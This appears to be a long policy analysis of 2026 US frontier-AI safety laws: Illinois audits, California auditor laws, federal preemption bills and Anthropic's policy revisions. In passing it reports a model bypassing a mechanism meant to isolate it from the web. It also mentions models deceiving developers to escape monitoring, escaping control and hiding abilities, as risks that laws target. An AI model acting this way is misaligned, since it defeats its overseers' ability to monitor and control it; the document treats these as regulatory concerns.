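The 19 May rewrite also changed when federal rules can substitute for the state's. The earlier text let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule on incidents. The final Act lets a developer meet all of the Act's duties by following a federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

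The rewrite also copied New York's registration requirement, but with statements due every year instead of every two years, and New York's rule that large developers pay the cost of administering the law. It specified that a company was not the developer of a version of its model modified by someone unconnected with the company, a clarification trade groups had asked California for in 2025. The final Illinois Act does not contain this provision.

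### Who supported the audit

Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that the amendments reflected requests from the emergency management agency, the non-profit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. She does not say who asked for which change, but the rules on auditors' competence and independence can be traced to John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader. On 13 May Curran, then an opponent of the bill, complained that nothing in it would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". The rules, which made the audit duty stricter, followed six days later, and Curran eventually became one of the bill's chief co-sponsors.

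OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, arguing that regulation should be federal. By 2026 it wanted several large states to adopt matching laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because frontier developers will operate in all of them.

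The audit departs from that common standard. Jeremy Kudon, head of the American Innovators Network, told senators that it broke the principle of "three states all following the same framework". It adds work but doesn't conflict with California's or New York's law, since neither prevents a company from having an audit.

Kudon also called the audit an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. Such startups have far less than $500 million in revenue, so they would not need an audit. He replied that $500 million is "actually not that much money" as the industry grows. That may turn out to be true, but a company with that much revenue can afford lawyers, and even a $1 million audit would cost it 0.2% of its revenue.

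### California's two laws for auditors

Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires developers to have an audit, according to descriptions by supporters and the press. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The Government Operations Agency will run the framework from 1 January, and the verification organisations must have appropriate expertise. AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The two laws therefore add no substantive safety requirements for developers.

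McNerney said SB 813 put into law one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group. The group recommended assessment by outsiders, which developers could already arrange before SB 813. The state has added a way to tell which assessors are qualified. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes Newsom as saying that AI demands "sustained action from every level of government", but SB 53 still has no audit clause.

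The California laws may matter most for Illinois, which requires audits but has no body to approve the auditors. A developer that chose a firm from California's register would find it easier to show that the firm was competent. If Illinois or New York later requires accredited auditors, as Gounardes's New York bill would from 2029, it could start from California's standards.

### The objections to mandatory audits

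Ninia Linero of TechNet told the Illinois Senate that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. In Illinois, the auditor compares what the company did with what it promised. If a company promises in its framework that two named teams will approve every release, the auditor needs only the approval records, and a national standard would not make the answer clearer. The lack of standards would be a serious problem if the auditor had to decide whether a model was safe.

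The objection is stronger when a framework is vague. Generally accepted auditing standards developed for financial accounts and mostly concern how to gather and document evidence, so they give little help to an auditor who has to decide whether safeguards were "adequate". Keeping Didech's clause on unclear promises could have reduced this problem, but the Illinois Senate dropped it and made the audits more subjective by asking auditors to judge which deviations are material.

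A shortage of auditors is a weaker objection here than it was to the EU's rules on testing models. Few companies need an audit. The San Francisco Public Press counted five in the Bay Area that met SB 53's thresholds in 2025, and Illinois uses the same thresholds. If there are ten nationwide by 2028 and each audit takes a team three months, three teams could complete them all within a year. The Act does not tie audits to model releases or to a common date, so companies can spread them over the year. Much of the work also resembles ordinary compliance auditing, and firms that already do this could hire technical specialists on contract.

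Unlike the EU code, which excuses a developer that fails to find an evaluator, the Act does not excuse one that fails to find an auditor. This is harsher on developers, but it also removes the temptation to escape the audit by offering terms that no auditor would accept. The 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit requirement should give audit firms enough time to prepare.

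The problem of payment is harder to solve. A developer chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. The Act bans fees that depend on the result and bars the auditor and developer from investing in each other. It does not define "financial interest", limit how many years a firm can audit the same client, or expressly stop a firm from advising a company on its framework and then auditing its compliance.

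This is an argument for changing who chooses the auditor, and Illinois already has a way to pay for it. Large developers must share the agency's costs of administering the Act, so the legislature could have the agency appoint the auditors and recover their fees in the same way. Until then, publication offers some protection because the auditor must sign the report and disclose its methods and conflicts of interest. If a firm approved a company shortly before a scandal, its name would be on the published report.

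Confidentiality is a legitimate concern because an auditor may see descriptions of how a company guards its model weights, or test results that would help someone build a weapon. Requiring the auditor to read such material on the company's premises is sensible. A ban on notes is more troublesome because an auditor with no notes or copies may be unable to support a finding that the company disputes. The Act does not explicitly require that restrictions leave the auditor able to do the job properly. A developer that restricted its auditor too much would risk a claim that it had not had the audit the Act requires, but someone would first have to complain.

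The same concern is a much weaker reason to hide parts of the report from the Attorney General. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests, so a competitor could not obtain them that way. Hackers might still steal them from a state computer. Didech's later bill would have let the Attorney General "inspect" the full report on request, and state lawyers could have read it at the company's offices without keeping a copy.

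### Following a framework and being safe

Suppose a company's framework says it will test whether a model can help with biological weapons by asking it 100 written questions, and will release the model if it answers fewer than 60 correctly. The model answers 50 correctly, and the company releases it. An auditor would report full compliance, even though the questions may test only textbook knowledge and the model may be very good at working out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. Another company might get a bad report for skipping a promised test of a harmless model.

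When Pritzker signed the bill, Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape it, acknowledged that a company could do everything in its framework "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He wants outsiders to evaluate the models' risks and judge when the models are ready for release. Like SB 53, the Illinois Act requires companies only to describe how they approach using outside assessors.

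A compliance audit is still worth having. California and New York depend mostly on whistleblowers and companies' own disclosures to learn when a developer has broken its framework. The Illinois audit gives an outsider regular access to the records, which makes the framework much easier to enforce. The audit may also lead companies to promise less, but they would have to publish the weaker framework.

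A clean report could also mislead people, because a company might advertise that independent auditors had approved its models when they had approved only its record-keeping. The Act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk should cover the worst claims of this kind. Schweikert reports that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab worries modest standards will "get locked in as the long-term norm".

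TechNet's complaint about missing standards is largely right when applied to judging whether a model is safe, which would require agreement on which tests to run and how much risk is acceptable. Didech's later bill took an intermediate approach, requiring a plan that would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk "if successfully implemented". The Attorney General could therefore have challenged the company with the 100 questions for having a bad plan, even though it had followed the plan perfectly. The bill did not define unreasonable risk, and its auditors would still have checked only compliance, clarity, redactions and honesty. But it would have set a minimum standard for the frameworks, which the final Act lacks.

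## Federal bills of 2026 and the proposal to override state law

Congress has not enacted any of the frontier AI bills drafted in 2026, so the drafts can be compared only with each other and with the state laws they would override.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By September senators were negotiating their own bill, and in October Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. All four proposals would override some state laws, but House plans from November 2026 would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal rules.

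The Senate rejected an earlier, cruder version of the idea in July 2025, when it voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the White House science office to recommend a federal law overriding conflicting state laws, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), Gibson Dunn expected the order itself to have little practical effect in the short and medium term.

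### How preemption removes a duty without amending it

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. A preemption clause relies on that rule to list the kinds of state law that states may no longer enforce. The text of the state statute does not change. Suppose a developer skips a test that it promised in its safety framework, and California's Attorney General sues for $1 million under SB 53. The developer would ask the court to dismiss the case because federal law bars it. The duty would still appear in SB 53, but it would have lost its penalty and therefore its substantive safety content.

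Preemption in effect deletes a state safety duty if the federal law has no equivalent. If the federal law does have one, it in effect replaces the state duty, and the two need to be compared like any other pair of drafts to see whether safety suffers.

How many state laws a federal ban overrides depends on its wording. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay from the legal research group LawAI, ranks some common formulas by breadth. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI would cover almost any law that mentions AI, while a ban on laws that "expressly regulate" a subject covers only those that name it. The June draft, which covers state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, falls between the two.

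Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of certain pig meat. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the ban because the ban, though worded as a rule about sales, in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the June draft by banning the sale of models trained without certain precautions.

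Most preemption proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws. Bullock notes that experts disagree about exactly what the term means, but that such a law at least does not single out AI. Ordinary negligence law would therefore be exempt, but SB 53 would not.

### The June draft's duties

The draft borrows heavily from state law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. Frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model. They would also have to notify the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

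Its main addition is the independent verification organisation, a private auditor that CAISI would license. The auditor would check every six months whether a large developer had followed its own framework. It would also judge whether the framework was good enough, which the Illinois auditor does not do.

Federal fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe $30 million, whereas Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal formula may be less strict, because state laws do not clearly cap what a developer can owe for a single day. That could matter if a state proved many violations at once, but the federal daily count is likely to matter more for a breach that lasts weeks.

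### Which state clauses would stop applying

The draft defines "development" as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it, evaluating it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. A separate exemption protects state rules on "post-deployment activities". The table applies that wording to the three state laws. The results are predictions, because no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating".

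| State clause | Where | Effect of the June draft | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Stops applying | Nearly the same duty, plus power to set minimum quality by regulation |
| Publish a report on each new model | All three | Very probably stops | Nearly the same duty |
| Send the state summaries of risks from in-house use | All three | Probably stops | Reports to CAISI |
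| Report safety incidents | All three | Stops for incidents before release; unclear afterwards | 15 days, with no need for anyone to be hurt |
| Have a yearly compliance audit | Illinois | Stops | Licensed verifier, every six months |
| File an ownership statement before developing a model | New York, Illinois | Stops | None |
| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | California, Illinois | Unclear | Covers reports of violations of federal AI law |
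| Plan a public computing cluster | California | Continues | None needed |

The incident rules are hard to classify because a thief can steal a model's weights before or after its release. A state rule about such theft concerns development when it applies during training, but it might count as post-deployment regulation when it applies after release. The whistleblower rules are about employment, so a court could decide that they do not regulate model development.

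The June draft has a stronger rule on reporting theft than the state laws it would replace. All three states require a developer to report a theft only once someone has been killed or injured, and the draft drops that condition. New York and Illinois would lose their 72-hour deadline, but that matters little if the authorities learn of thefts they would otherwise never have heard about. The draft omits one kind of incident that the states cover, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

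The June draft's whistleblower section would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no rule. California law protects some safety staff who report such dangers. If a court decided that the draft overrode California's protection, those staff would have no equivalent.

The preemption clause would expire after three years. If Congress had passed the draft on 1 January 2027, Illinois could not have enforced its audit requirement until 2030, two years after the audits were due to begin. Federal verification would have been in place for most of those two years if CAISI had licensed verifiers on time.

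The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as "federalizing" the three frontier laws, since state attorneys general could enforce the new federal duties. It lists AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, as one that the draft would "preempt". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting a law.

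AB 2013 shows how far the clause extends beyond catastrophic risk. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly also override parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state rules on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. The federal draft has no child safety rules to replace these.

### What changed between June and July

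The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the outline of the June draft's safety provisions but drops the draft's many other subjects, such as education and workforce statistics. It strengthens some of the safety provisions and weakens others.

| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Replaced |
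| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Raised |
| Model deceives its developer | Not reportable | Reportable if it shows increased catastrophic risk | Added |
| Check on compliance | Licensed verifier, every six months | Competent outside auditor, every year | Lowered |
| Check on whether precautions are adequate | All large developers | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Narrowed |
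| Power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce | Added |
| Ownership statements | None | Required every year | Added |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | None | Deleted |
| Money for the regulator | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | No general budget | Deleted |
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Narrowed |
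| End of preemption | After three years | None | Deleted |

The new test for which developers have the main duties partly answers the complaint about New York's revenue threshold, because it can cover a developer that spends heavily but sells little. A company with no revenue would still be exempt from those duties. The ordinary audit closely follows the Illinois law but usefully corrects its treatment of secrecy. A developer that redacts a report before publishing it must send the complete text to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

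The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. None of the three state laws sets such a minimum. A federal rule could require particular tests, which would give auditors something definite to check.

A licensed verifier would judge whether the largest developers' precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill's definition, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model that would bring $300 billion in benefits but has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass on this arithmetic, because the expected damage is $50 billion. A similar cost-benefit route was removed from the draft EU code in December 2024.

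A developer that fails even this test may not have to do much in response. Bullock complained that the June draft did not make clear what would happen if a verifier found a developer's precautions inadequate. The July bill gives the developer 14 days to describe its response. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that response is enough, which the developer must include in a report to the Under Secretary. But the bill sets no fine for leaving the risk at an unacceptable level. The Under Secretary must make rules on when corrective action is mandatory, though the wording is unclear about whether those rules would bind the developer or the verifier.

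The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. But the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who made such a report. State whistleblower laws would probably still apply, because they fall outside the three subjects on which the bill overrides state law.

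### The narrower preemption clause

A later release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the preemption clause was narrowed in response to the central concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that now supports the bill. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets.

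The wording does not fully match that aim. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. A court could take "new" to mean anything beyond the federal duties, or only obligations a state creates after the bill passes. Under the second interpretation, the three laws the sponsors had in mind would remain enforceable.

The clause also covers more than the federal incident-reporting duties. Only developers that use more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents to the Under Secretary, but states could not require reports about any AI model. If a thief stole the weights of a model trained with 10^25 operations, federal law would not require a report, and states could not require one either. The Under Secretary may raise the federal threshold but not lower it, so any change would exempt more developers from federal reporting.

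The three subjects on which the bill overrides state law do not include a ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York's legislature passed in June 2025, or a duty of reasonable care, like SB 1047's. The bill therefore appears to let states adopt the strictest duties they have considered, even though it forbids them to require a report. A developer would argue that Congress meant to occupy the whole field, and could cite a sentence that protects state rules on using AI only if they put no obligations on developers over "release". However, that sentence limits an exception and does not itself forbid anything.

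### Who could stop a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or in-house use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No enacted state law grants a comparable power.

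The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". A risk can be present long before anyone is hurt, so a Secretary could read the power broadly. Developers would also have little protection during the first 45 days. They could ask a court to lift a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and the Commerce Department would hold any hearing they demanded.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds, in response to recent events. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model entirely. He argues that the government had to improvise with legally doubtful powers because Congress had given it no proper ones. The FRONTIER Act would replace some of that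 improvisation with deadlines, written reasons and reports to Congress.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Senate negotiators' draft would give the government a similar power, letting it block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty would revive an idea American legislators had dropped after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was not known what the penalties would be or whether they would apply before harm occurred.

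Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to test their models. The draft would also override state laws, but it is unclear which ones without the wording.

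### The leaked Anthropic draft

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

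The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or set standards, and that the government would find it much harder to block a model. Bullock predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had earlier defended SB 1047's amendments, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

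The criticism of the evaluators is convincing. Illinois also lets a developer choose and pay its auditor, but it at least requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence. The FRONTIER Act's licensing goes further, because a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected.

Requiring a court's approval is easier to defend because it would guard against a Secretary who blocked a model for political reasons. Anthropic had seen four months earlier how abruptly the government could act. But a judge would need time to understand the evidence while a possibly dangerous model stayed in use. A better compromise, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft includes, might let an order take effect at once but expire within days unless a court confirmed it.

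Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. As of 20 October, it had not yet done so. More precise wording alone would not address the objections about licensing or the power to block models.

### The argument for one national standard

Obernolte and Trahan gave uniformity as one of their main reasons for the June draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the usual argument that a single baseline supports innovation by reducing fragmentation. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan).

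So far there are three similar state laws on frontier AI, and complying with all three mainly adds duplicate paperwork. A single federal report that states could also read would avoid that duplication.

Congress could achieve much of this saving without preemption. California and New York can already accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole Act by following a federal rule that includes audits at least as strict as the state's. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit is so similar to the Illinois audit that it might well qualify.

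Bullock makes a better argument for federal rules, which is that states lack the capacity to administer such rules themselves. Writing technical standards and licensing auditors takes expertise that the Commerce Department has or could hire, and that Illinois could not easily match. He also thinks any serious response to national security risks will have to come from the federal government, which should therefore start building that capacity early. The June draft would have helped by authorising $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million. The July bill gives the Under Secretary more duties but authorises no general budget for them.

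This argument supports federal rules, but it does not justify overriding state rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn rules that now serve as a floor into a "federal ceiling." Bullock himself objects on similar grounds. He considers the draft's safety provisions the best yet proposed, but he would reject it as written because it would stop states from passing new laws from 2027 through 2029, when the risks may be greater and Congress may again be slow. He would accept a clause that overrode only the state duties that federal law replaced.

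The FRONTIER Act comes close to that bargain but has no end date. If federal audits proved useless in 2031, Illinois could not revive its own audits unless Congress changed the law. A sunset clause would force Congress to return to the subject, an argument Trahan's office made for the three-year limit in June.

The November House plans would avoid this problem because they keep stronger state laws. A state could shorten a deadline or demand a better audit while federal rules protected everyone else. Developers would still face several sets of rules, so the plans give up some of the uniformity the sponsors wanted. That loss would matter most if two states banned the release of dangerous models under different tests, but the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause does not clearly prevent that either.

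A single federal standard also depends on who runs the Commerce Department. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. As a safeguard, the sponsors would also let state attorneys general enforce the federal duties. But under the FRONTIER Act, a state's lawsuit must pause once the federal Attorney General sues over the same violation, and can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement could therefore end a stricter state case.

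## Voluntary commitments and company safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois all require a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so companies write much of the detail of their own legal duty. These frameworks began as voluntary documents. METR introduced the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first framework that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with one.

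Two leading developers now keep separate documents for legal compliance, so a company that rewrites its voluntary framework may not be changing its legal duty. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk "in separate compliance frameworks", according to a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU code in May 2026 and kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

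If either company broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary document, it could argue that state law did not cover that promise. An attorney general could reply that California law defines a framework by its contents rather than its title. The voluntary documents therefore still matter, but it is uncertain how much of them a state can enforce.

### The White House, G7 and Seoul texts

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any available at the time, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. In October, the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The negotiators did not publish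 working drafts of the White House or Seoul texts, so the table compares the three final versions.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | By staff and outsiders, before release | A mix of methods, including independent outside tests | By staff, and by outsiders where appropriate |
| Model weights | Invest in protection against hackers and insiders | Invest in strong security | Invest in protection against hackers and insiders |
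| When to hold back a model | No rule | Do not develop or deploy AI in ways that pose substantial risks | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below set thresholds |
| What to publish | Each new model's abilities and limits | The same, and policies for managing risk | A safety framework |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The G7 code has the broadest rule against dangerous models, but it does not define a substantial risk or include a step for deciding whether a model poses one. The Seoul text provides a procedure in which a company sets thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explains how it will stay below them, and in the extreme case does not develop or deploy the model. The company chooses the thresholds, as it later would under the EU code, and it can revise its approach if it explains the change publicly.

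The Seoul commitments make no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed them, and have since published frameworks in which their precautions depend partly on what other developers do. The companies could reconcile these frameworks with the commitments by setting thresholds according to how much danger a model adds to what already exists, but a company's limit would then rise whenever a competitor released a more dangerous model.

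None of the three texts creates a penalty, so none has substantive safety content under the definition used here. But the Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025, and later that year SB 53 required a similar document from large developers.

### The accord of September 2026

President Trump published a new voluntary text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the signatories were the chief executives of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord calls for four things:

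- internal controls that track dangerous abilities, check alignment and block cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an outside auditor to verify that they work
- an independent board committee to read the auditor's reports and oversee repairs

The auditor's task is broader than Illinois's compliance check because a control can be in place as promised and still fail. Deutscher notes that a month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

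The list has no rule on when to withhold a model, so the accord is weaker than the Seoul text on that point. The accord also has no legal force. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU code, under which the Commission can investigate a broken commitment.

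### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy matched each level of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards were not ready in time, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

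Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels for models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing develop new biological weapons. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing ones and will apply to more uses.

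Anthropic still commits to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

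Neither commitment covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. A single secretive competitor could also keep the second commitment from applying, because Anthropic would lack the required evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often have too little information to be sure which scenario it is in.

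Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only where a commitment required it. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could also pause in other cases. The current version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment requires it, but this does not oblige it to pause.

### Smaller changes between Anthropic's versions

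| Version | Loosened | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin in tests | Threshold for models that speed up AI research; reports on abilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None |
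| 3.0, February 2026 | General promise to pause withdrawn | Risk reports every three to six months; public safety goals; outside review of some reports |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can demand outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new weapons requires a model that can replace a leading specialist | The same threshold covers weapons as harmful as COVID-19, not only far worse ones |
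| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance | The company must disclose each redaction |

Anthropic justifies several of the early changes by what it learned from using the policy. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from some tests. In one area, its tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required, equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic said its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, which is a good reason to drop the figure. The missed deadline is a weaker reason to double the three-month interval between evaluations, although Anthropic also argued that the shorter interval forced its teams to rush.

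Anthropic's reason for excluding sophisticated insiders from its security standard is less convincing. It argued that the biological threat it was guarding against involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. But one employee who stole the weights could post them online, where anyone could download them. The change lowered the security requirement eight days before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard to a model.

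The definition of "highly capable", on which both commitments to delay depend, has also changed. In February the phrase covered a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also qualifies if progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate the company has seen without significant help from AI, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. The threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere. The new definition may better measure runaway progress, but it could also postpone when the commitments apply.

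The additions in version 3.0 are valuable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the company's case that misalignment risk is low into separate claims and includes a section on how that case could be wrong, for instance if models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that stop readers from judging its conclusions, or when the trust asks for it.

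Anthropic's public goals are not binding, but they may still push the company to act. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal in October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards and compared the results with those of outside testers paid for finding weaknesses.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

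The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They pointed out that earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. They also conceded that the policy could easily give the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the essay replied that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional, and could have stated a condition about competitors directly if it had meant one.

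Anthropic had kept the power to change its policy, as the defence says, but the critic is right about what most readers would have understood. The May 2025 version's opening commitment has no condition about competitors, and a right to revise a promise is different from a condition in it. Governments, employees and customers who relied on the promise had to allow for a change of policy, but they had no reason to think the promise already depended on what OpenAI or Google did.

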